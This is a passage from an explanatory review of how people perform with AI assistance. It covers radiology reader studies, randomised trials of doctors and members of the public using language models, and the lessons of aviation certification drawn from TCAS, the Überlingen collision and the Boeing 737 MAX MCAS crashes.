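In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), physicians followed most of the AI's mistakes but still improved substantially with its help. Thirteen US physicians looked for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 ultrasound images, a third of which contained one. They read every image with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart.

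| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.689 | 0.909 |
| Sensitivity | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Time per image | 40 seconds | 23 seconds |

The AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Physicians followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of the cases where it raised a false alarm. Their accuracy still improved greatly with the AI because unaided physicians were wrong much more often than the AI was. The sensitivities and specificities above imply that an average physician misjudged about 28% of the 750 images alone and 12% with the AI.

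Even without AI, physicians would have made some of the mistakes they "followed". They missed 46% of abnormalities when unaided, and probably a higher share of those that were difficult for the AI.

Morisset and colleagues take the corrected AI errors as a sign of "human-AI synergy", but the overall error rates give little support for this. Physicians using the AI misjudged about as many images as the AI alone, although the two percentages may not count cases in the same way. If the percentages are comparable, physicians corrected roughly three AI errors in every 100 images and added about three new ones. The study is strong evidence that physicians do better with the AI than without it (augmentation), but not that they also do better than the AI alone (complementarity).

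Agreement between physicians also rose, from 0.26 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Better readings explain part of the increase, but physicians who follow the same AI will also agree when it is wrong. A second physician using the same software would therefore be a weaker safeguard than you might infer from the agreement score.

The gain in an ordinary clinic is likely to be smaller. Physicians there see moving images and the whole examination, and some of the physicians in the study did not spend most of their working time on fetal ultrasound. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

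### Bowel obstruction in children

*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the reverse problem. In intussusception, one part of a young child's bowel slides into the next and can block it. Ultrasound detects this very reliably, but not every hospital has someone to perform it at all hours, so doctors may use an X-ray to help decide which children need an ultrasound. The signs on an X-ray are subtle, and radiologists miss about half of cases.

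Three radiologists judged X-rays from 158 children, 49 of whom had the condition. Six months later, they judged the same X-rays with an AI whose sensitivity and specificity on its own were both 81.7%.

| Radiologist | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First-year resident | 59.2% → 51.0% | 55.0% → 92.7% |
| Second-year resident | 42.9% → 40.8% | 87.2% → 92.7% |
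| Specialist | 46.9% → 51.0% | 89.0% → 93.6% |
| All three | 49.7% → 47.6% | 77.1% → 93.0% |

The AI found about 40 of the 49 sick children. The radiologists found about 23 on average when they saw its answer, one fewer than without it. They accepted its negative results for healthy children but rejected many of its correct positive results. This is probably because radiologists are reluctant to report an obstruction when they can't see any sign of it, and the AI's heatmap shows only which part of the image it used, not what it found there.

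With the AI, the radiologists' AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.792, and their total errors fell from about 50 to 33. But the X-ray is meant to catch children who need an ultrasound, and the radiologists using the AI still missed about 26 of them. They would also have sent about eight healthy children for unnecessary scans. The AI alone would have missed nine sick children and sent 20 healthy ones. The AI's errors are clearly preferable, because a missed obstruction can cut off the blood supply to the bowel.

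Radiologists also discounted AI warnings in the Swedish screening study ScreenTrustCAD. DOTmed reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

### Who gains and who loses

As in the Twilt study, less experienced readers usually gain more from AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women. With AI, sensitivity rose from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior residents and from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior residents. Among consultants it rose only from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) describes the same pattern across studies of broken bones.

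They are also easier to mislead. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The table shows how often readers still rated those scans as unremarkable:

| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
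| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups were equally good at clearing these scans without AI, so they differed in how they responded to the false alarm. Experience protected radiologists less completely on mammograms. In the Pesapane study, the most experienced readers still followed about 30% of the altered ratings, while the least experienced followed about 40%.

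Inexperienced readers may change their answers more often, which would explain both patterns. In the prostate study by Ponsiglione and colleagues, the two residents made 19 of the 35 changes, and the two experts made seven. Readers who often change their answers will gain a lot if the AI is accurate and lose a lot if it isn't. So even if trainees showed the largest average gain, a hospital can't assume that the AI is safe for them.

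Experience only roughly predicts who will benefit from AI. Each group in these studies had only a few people, and each group in the Pesapane study had only two. Some apparent effects of AI may also be due to training. The first-year resident in the bowel study had six more months of practice before reading the X-rays with AI, which could explain part of the large rise in specificity.

Specialists can also benefit, even from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested seven radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bones. Working alone, the radiologists judged 83.4% of examinations correctly and the AI 74.8%. With the AI, the radiologists judged 90.7% correctly. When they changed their judgement of an image to agree with the AI, they were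 right 82.8% of the time. Most of the improvement came from withdrawing false alarms.

But the result depends on whether you count examinations or fractures. An examination can include several images and several fractures, and a radiologist gets credit for it by marking any image as abnormal. With the AI, the radiologists gave the right overall answer for more children but found slightly fewer individual fractures (about 165 of 206 without the AI and 159 with it).

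AI assistance can also leave some patients worse off even when it improves average accuracy. Suppose an AI finds 90 of 100 cancers. Unaided radiologists find 72 of those 90 and seven of the ten that the AI misses, for a total of 79. With the AI, they find 82 of the 90 but only four of the other ten, for a total of 86. They find seven more cancers overall but miss three that they would have found unaided. That may well be worth accepting, but a hospital can reduce the loss only if it knows which cancers its AI tends to miss.

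### What planted errors can and cannot show

In both the Dratsch and Pesapane experiments, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and in the Taib study the AI was wrong in 28 of 60 cases. Researchers include this many errors because an AI that is wrong 2% of the time would make only about one error in 60 ordinary cases.

The total harm in these experiments is therefore much greater than it would be in practice. If radiologists follow 36% of wrong ratings, an AI that is wrong in 30% of cases will mislead them in 108 of every 1,000 cases, while one that is wrong in 3% will mislead them in 11. The advantage of experience also shrinks when fewer suggestions are wrong. With the accuracy rates from the Dratsch experiment, the most experienced group would be about 10 percentage points more accurate than the least experienced if 30% of suggestions were wrong, but only about 4 points more accurate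 if 5% were.

These calculations assume that people respond to errors in the same way however rare they are, which is probably false. Radiologists who often see an AI fail have reason to check it, but after months without noticing a failure, they may check less. An experiment with frequent errors could therefore underestimate how often they would follow a rare error. Even if they followed wrong ratings twice as often, the AI that is wrong in 3% of cases would mislead them in only about 22 of every 1,000 cases.

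As with the simulated AIs in the seven clinical studies, it matters which cases researchers choose for the AI's errors. Shifting a rating by one category can put an error on an easy image. A real AI's errors often fall on images that confuse people too, as the 21% unaided specificity in the Taib study suggests. Readers may therefore find planted errors easier to correct.

Beliefs about the system matter too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment believed the AI was a new product and had not used it at work. They had just seen it give ten right answers in a row, and their mistakes could not harm patients.

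Planted errors are most useful for comparing ways of presenting the same advice. A researcher can give everyone the same wrong suggestions, randomly vary the order of work or the display, and count how many people follow the suggestions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people are vulnerable and that design can change how vulnerable they are, not as an estimate of how often errors occur in screening. A hospital cannot learn from such an experiment whether the AI does more good than harm, because that also depends on how often the AI is right and how well people use its correct suggestions.

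The favourable studies have some of the same weaknesses. A third of the ultrasound images and half of the mammograms in Singapore contained an abnormality, and the physicians knew their answers would not affect anyone's care. CAD also did well on test sets before it failed to improve screening in ordinary practice. Today's systems are far more accurate than CAD, which is a good reason to expect better results, but hospitals will still need to compare how many cancers they find and how many women they recall before and after adopting the new systems.

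## Doctors and patients using language models

A radiologist doesn't have to describe a scan to an AI that receives the same image, but a language model usually answers what its user types. If a doctor leaves out a symptom or asks too narrow a question, the model may give a worse answer than it could have, so a team can lose accuracy before the doctor reads any advice. Even when researchers test the AI "alone", someone has to write the question.

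### Diagnosis and treatment with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a random half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and suggested next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

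The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

Only 4 of the 19 points in these scores are for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 are for plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, so the scores are not the share of patients diagnosed correctly. The doctors spent about nine minutes on each case, while GPT-4 can write out a full list of findings in seconds. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore reflect thoroughness rather than better diagnosis.

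Goh and colleagues followed this with a trial on treatment and testing decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). Ninety-two doctors worked on five cases in which new information arrived in stages. They scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The assisted doctors did about as well as the model, but the confidence interval runs from 9 points worse than the model to 7 points better.

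The assisted doctors also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Longer answers tended to score higher, and wrong answers lost no points. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. Graders judged that 7.7% of the assisted answers and 7.5% of the unassisted ones could cause severe harm, so the assisted doctors' plans scored higher but were not visibly safer.

### The human work behind "AI alone"

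In the diagnosis trial, the researchers developed the prompt for the AI-alone arm over several rounds, following established advice on prompt writing. A physician on the team then entered it with the text of each case. The doctors given GPT-4 had to decide for themselves what to ask, and 16 of the 25 normally used such models less than once a month. The 92% is therefore GPT-4's result with a skilled prompt writer, and the gap between 92% and 76% reflects both who wrote the prompt and who gave the final answer.

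Clinicians had also examined the patients and summarised the findings before GPT-4 was given the cases. Goh and colleagues give this as one reason not to treat their result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

The AI's score is still meaningful despite this hidden human input, because a hospital could pay for a good prompt once and use it for every patient. But the score then applies to a product with a built-in prompt and a complete case summary, which is different from giving doctors a chatbot.

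### Two workflows with a built-in prompt

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested such a product, a customised GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy clinicians used it on the same six cases as in the 2024 trial, with the same scoring. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%. With only the usual resources, the score was 75%.

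The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, but the results section gives 87%. Neither team's result was statistically different from the AI's, but the trial had only 30 AI answers and could easily have missed a real gap of several points.

Everett and colleagues credit the design of the tool for the improvement over the 2024 trial, since the scores for unaided doctors and for the AI alone had barely changed. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to use either the customised or the ordinary GPT-4. The later participants also had more practice, as 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in 2024.

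The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the same clinicians who later revised them, so some of their improvement may be due to taking a second look. In a trial described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 doctors diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, then reconsidered them with either a certified AI tool or ordinary search. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with search. Without the search group, the AI would have appeared to add 11 points. Doctors took 94 seconds per case with the AI and 206 with search. This speed is a benefit if accuracy really is equal, though Yesil Science treats it as a danger.

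Everett and colleagues also found that the AI copied the doctors' diagnoses. When doctors answered first, they pasted their diagnoses in with the case, and the AI had instructions to ignore these until it had done its own analysis. In a sample of these cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. A doctor could therefore mistake a repetition of their own opinion for confirmation.

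### A trial with GPT-5

Doctors can do worse than an AI even after seeing its answer, which suggests that poor prompting isn't the whole problem. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, gave up to three diagnoses for complex kidney cases. Those in the AI group answered, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had already written, and could then revise their answer. The correct diagnosis was among the three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

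The participants did not write the prompts, so their prompting can't explain the remaining gap of 20 points. In 178 cases, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but participants corrected only 85 of these answers. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Like the radiologists in the knee MRI study, these doctors lost far more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They could not question GPT-5 about its reasoning, though, and doing so might have persuaded some of them.

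The gain over unaided doctors may be larger than it would be in a clinic, because the control group had no other reference sources. The AI group's first answers, given before they had help, were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the control group. Participants may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. If so, first answers can understate what people can do unaided, although the baseline in the Everett trial was close to that of the separate control group in 2024.

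GPT-5 is the newest model in these trials, and stronger ones have already replaced it. Studies of newer models often don't test doctors working with the AI. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists eight comparisons between doctors and language models, of which only three measured doctors using the AI. Two are the trials by Goh and colleagues. The third, by McDuff and colleagues, tested a version of Google's older PaLM 2 on published cases and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first ten listed. The studies of OpenAI's later model o1 measured it alone. It scored 89% on management decisions and doctors scored 34%, but we can't tell from those scores how doctors would do with it.

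The table shows how far each team closed the gap between unaided doctors and the AI. The scores measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task and model | Human alone | Team | AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Treatment, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4 first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
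| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4 second | 75% | 82% | 90% | 47% |
| Published cases, PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

Every doctor-AI team scored higher than the unaided doctors and lower than the AI alone, though some of these differences could be due to chance. The share of the gap between doctors and AI that the teams closed varies too much for a hospital to predict a team's score from the scores of the unaided doctors and the AI alone.

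### Pooled results and real clinics

In the meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which covers ten studies published up to June 2025, teams did not always beat the AI alone. In two studies that scored diagnosis or management, clinicians with a language model did 4.9 points better on average, but the prediction interval, the likely range of the effect in a new setting, runs from −32 to +41 points. Language models improved the quality of clinical documents, yet factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. A well-organised note can score highly for quality and still contain a mistake that affects treatment, so the clinician who signs it has to check the facts as well as the style.

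Training might help doctors use these models. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which appears to be an earlier report of that trial, states that all 60 doctors had received training. The trial therefore shows that the model helped trained doctors, but it does not show whether training made the model more helpful.

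As in the fetal ultrasound study, doctors would have made some of the mistakes they seem to copy from an AI even without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by running the AI, which used GPT-4o, in the background even when doctors couldn't see it. Thirteen Spanish doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they had seen its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors had a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool.

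Better answers to written cases may not improve patients' health. ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026) describes a trial in 16 clinics, where an AI tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans but did not significantly change how often treatment failed within 14 days. In Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* compared health workers' plans before and after AI feedback with the judgement of a physician who saw the same patient. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients, but their diagnoses did not come significantly closer to the physician's on average. They followed advice that matched the physician's decision only slightly more often than advice that didn't.

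### Members of the public

Patients are less able than doctors to judge a medical answer, and they may not know which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to choose what kind of help to seek, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a different chatbot. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

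When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If 33 in 100 chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 46 in 100 people in the control group would. Using a chatbot made no significant difference to whether people chose the right kind of help to seek. Chatbot users chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, and the models alone were correct only 56.3% of the time.

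The conversations show that useful information disappeared in two places.

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the user, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came from what people typed and how the models responded. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' responses were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

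The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. A list counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and wrong ones carried no penalty, so longer lists were more likely to succeed. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully or, if frightened, less clearly. The study took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions.

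Even so, the study is strong evidence against using AI-alone scores to decide whether a chatbot is safe for patients. Patients at home have to describe their symptoms and act on the advice, but the AI-alone test gave the model a doctor's written summary and didn't involve anyone acting on its advice. The test's ranking of the models was also a poor guide to how they did in conversation. Command R+ did worst when given the full scenario but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the differences in conversation could be due to chance.

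Models' scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did when using them. In some scenarios, users scored below 20% even though the models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

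A chatbot that interviews the patient might reduce the first loss. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a study by Tu and colleagues in which a specially trained version of PaLM 2 questioned patient actors by text. The model's leading diagnosis was correct in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for primary care doctors using the same text chat, which was unfamiliar to them. But these figures measure diagnostic accuracy, and a patient would still have to understand and follow the advice.

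## Flight crew and machine certified together

The chatbots in the study of UK adults did well on their own but not when ordinary people used them. Aviation law makes it harder to test equipment without its users. Before a large airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to show that a trained crew can operate the cockpit equipment safely, and has to consider how that crew will respond when something fails.

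### The rule on cockpit equipment

The main US rule is section 25.1302 of the airworthiness standards of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the text in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the manufacturer must show that trained crew members can safely perform all the tasks for which the equipment is intended. The equipment has to pass this test "individually and in combination with other such systems". The rule has three main requirements:

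- Controls and information must be clear, and the crew must be able to reach and use them as quickly as the task demands.
- The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene.
- As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage the errors that people can reasonably be expected to make with it.

The third requirement does not cover poor manual flying, recklessness or malice. The FAA adopted the rule in 2013 to reduce crew errors caused by bad design, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*. The European code has a rule with the same number. The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) explains how to comply with the FAA rule and is meant to match the European guidance.

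This tests the team, but it has no human baseline. A new display could pass even if crews did slightly better with the old one, as long as they could still work safely with it. In that respect, the test is more like the fixed targets for IDx-DR than a comparison with unaided people.

### Taking credit for the pilot's response

A separate rule, section 25.1309, covers failures. The manufacturer lists the ways a system could fail and classifies each by its effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. If the crew can easily counter a failure, the manufacturer may put it in a milder class. Engineers call this taking credit for the pilot's action.

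This credit can greatly loosen the limit on how often a failure may happen. Suppose a failure will destroy the aircraft unless the pilot responds correctly. If the manufacturer assumes that every pilot will, it may class the failure as major, which is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, rather than catastrophic, which is allowed only about once in a billion. But if one pilot in 100 responds too late, the failure will destroy the aircraft about once in ten million hours, a hundred times more often than the rules allow. Classing the failure as major is safe here only if pilots fail less than once in 10,000 attempts.

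### How TCAS depends on pilots

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) protects airliners from hitting each other. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, and when a collision may be less than about half a minute away, it gives the crew a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

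On most aircraft, the pilot has to carry out the manoeuvre that TCAS advises. TCAS times its advisories for a pilot who begins within five seconds and accelerates upwards or downwards at 0.25 g. Pilots can do this in simulators, but a slower or gentler response leaves less room between the aircraft.

Researchers measure the benefit with a risk ratio:

*Risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with TCAS ÷ near mid-air collisions without TCAS*

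A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These events are too rare to count in a trial, so researchers simulate them. They build a statistical model of how aircraft move when they meet, draw a large number of encounters from it, and run each one with and without the collision avoidance system TCAS. They then divide the number of near collisions with TCAS by the number without it. The first number includes both the near collisions that TCAS fails to prevent and any new ones that it causes. The ratio compares a team of pilots and TCAS with unaided pilots, and a value below 1 means that TCAS helps.

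MIT Lincoln Laboratory did this with 500,000 encounters to test TCAS version 7.1. When both crews followed their advisories, the risk ratio was 1.59%, compared with 1.61% for version 7.0. With either version, about 16 of every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without TCAS would remain.

Those figures assume full compliance. If neither crew responded in 10% of the encounters that would end in a near collision, TCAS would have no effect in those encounters. The risk ratio would rise to about 11% (0.9 × 1.59% + 0.1 × 100%), and 114 near collisions would remain instead of 16. This example is pessimistic because one aircraft can often avoid the other by itself. But it shows that better compliance can prevent far more near collisions than a better algorithm. Under full compliance, the update prevented only one near collision in 5,000.

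Average compliance can also mislead, because most advisories occur in encounters that would not have ended in a near collision anyway. If pilots ignore 10% of all advisories but 20% of those in encounters that would otherwise end in a near collision, the risk ratio in the example is about 21%, not 11%. Simulations that give pilots the same chance of responding in every encounter underestimate the risk compared with those in which that chance depends on the encounter.

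Records from real flights confirm that the problem is serious, although the numbers are small. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, analysed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close en route. In two of the seven most severe cases, a crew had not followed a TCAS advisory and only luck prevented a collision.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller working alone in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's traffic collision avoidance systems (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900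 feet, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

Either source of advice would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If both had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. TCAS did not send its advisories to the controller, and he did not know he was contradicting it. A simulation of TCAS with two obedient pilots would have missed this hazard because it would have left out the controller.

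A near miss over Japan in January 2001 had been a warning. A Boeing 747 descended on a controller's instruction despite a TCAS command to climb, and passed about ten metres below a DC-10 that was also descending.

The German investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

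Engineers also changed the software to cope better with pilots who don't comply. TCAS can reverse an advisory, for example from "descend" to "climb", but European observers had found that this worked badly when the other aircraft's pilots ignored their instruction. A correction proposed in 2004 became part of version 7.1. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which evaluated the proposal, noted that such corrections are difficult because a change that fixes one type of encounter often makes another worse. Version 7.1 also replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "level off".

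### The assumed response in the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots knew that TCAS existed and how they were supposed to respond to it. But when Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX, it counted on pilots to respond correctly to a system that their manuals did not mention.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up when it was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabiliser. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

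Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, immediately use the trim to relieve the force on the column and, if necessary, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure, which they were supposed to know by heart. Boeing therefore classed the failure as major, a class that did not require the more rigorous analyses that might have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

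The timing came from guidance for test flights. When test pilots try out a fault, they must wait before correcting it, because they know it is coming and would otherwise react unrealistically fast. The usual delay is one second to recognise the fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international panel of regulators, found that manufacturers had treated this delay as a prediction that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which a pilot could easily correct.

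The panel found no studies to support the four-second figure. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. As autopilots became more reliable, pilots had less reason to watch them closely, which probably made the assumption less realistic.

### What happened on the three flights

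On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew landed safely. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157.

The table gives response times on the two Lion Air flights, from the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

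| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Assumed correct response | 4 seconds |
| Flight 610, first activation: captain pulls the column | under 2 seconds |
| Flight 610, first activation: captain uses the trim | about 10 seconds |
| Flight 610, second activation: captain uses the trim | 8 seconds |
| Previous flight: crew understands the problem | 3 minutes 40 seconds |

The pilots pulled on the column almost at once, as people naturally do when the nose drops, but they took longer to find out what was wrong. Pulling on the column did not stop MCAS, which moved the stabiliser by about 2.3 degrees in the first ten seconds, roughly twice what the four-second assumption allowed for.

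One reason is that the faulty sensor caused several problems at once. The captain's control column shook for most of the flight, which normally means that the aircraft is about to stall. Other alerts warned that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser directly without simulating the sensor failure, so the test pilots had none of these warnings and only one clear symptom to diagnose. On flight 610, the first officer spent more than a minute looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, which would not have stopped MCAS.

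The assumption also treated all pilots as alike. The captain of flight 610 countered MCAS repeatedly for several minutes, then gave control to the first officer without explaining how much trim the aircraft needed. The first officer made only short corrections, and the force required on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they expected pilots to correct each one fully.

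By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had added a description of the fault and the correct procedure to the flight manual. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but the stabiliser had already moved so far that they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. They appear from the flight data to have turned the trim back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Telling pilots about the hazard was not enough, because a crew that carried out the procedure late faced a much harder task than the one Boeing had assessed.

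Boeing's safety case depended on pilots almost always succeeding, and it was refuted when they failed in two of the first three real attempts. Its assumptions did follow FAA guidance, and the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight eventually used the standard procedure successfully. False sensor readings were also rare. Boeing reported only 25 cases in which the stall warning had activated, mostly because of this kind of sensor, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s.

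Applying Section 25.1302 should have caught some of these problems, but Boeing did not identify MCAS as a system that had to comply with it, and nobody designed human-factors tests for MCAS. Because the MAX was a new version of an existing aircraft, the review also concentrated on the parts that had changed and the areas they affected. The sensor was unchanged, so its interaction with the new software received too little attention. The international panel recommended reviewing the whole aircraft, including the crew.

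### Changes after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors. An FAA official quoted by Shepardson (2019) said that MCAS would not operate if the sensors' readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could act only once unless the problem was completely resolved. These changes greatly reduce what the pilot has to do. According to the *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, the European review also looked beyond MCAS at the whole flight control system and how pilots interact with it.

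The assumptions behind other aircraft have changed more slowly. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert a failure might trigger, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. In 2023, an industry working group was still making proposals on pilot response times and choosing representative pilots for tests, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023).

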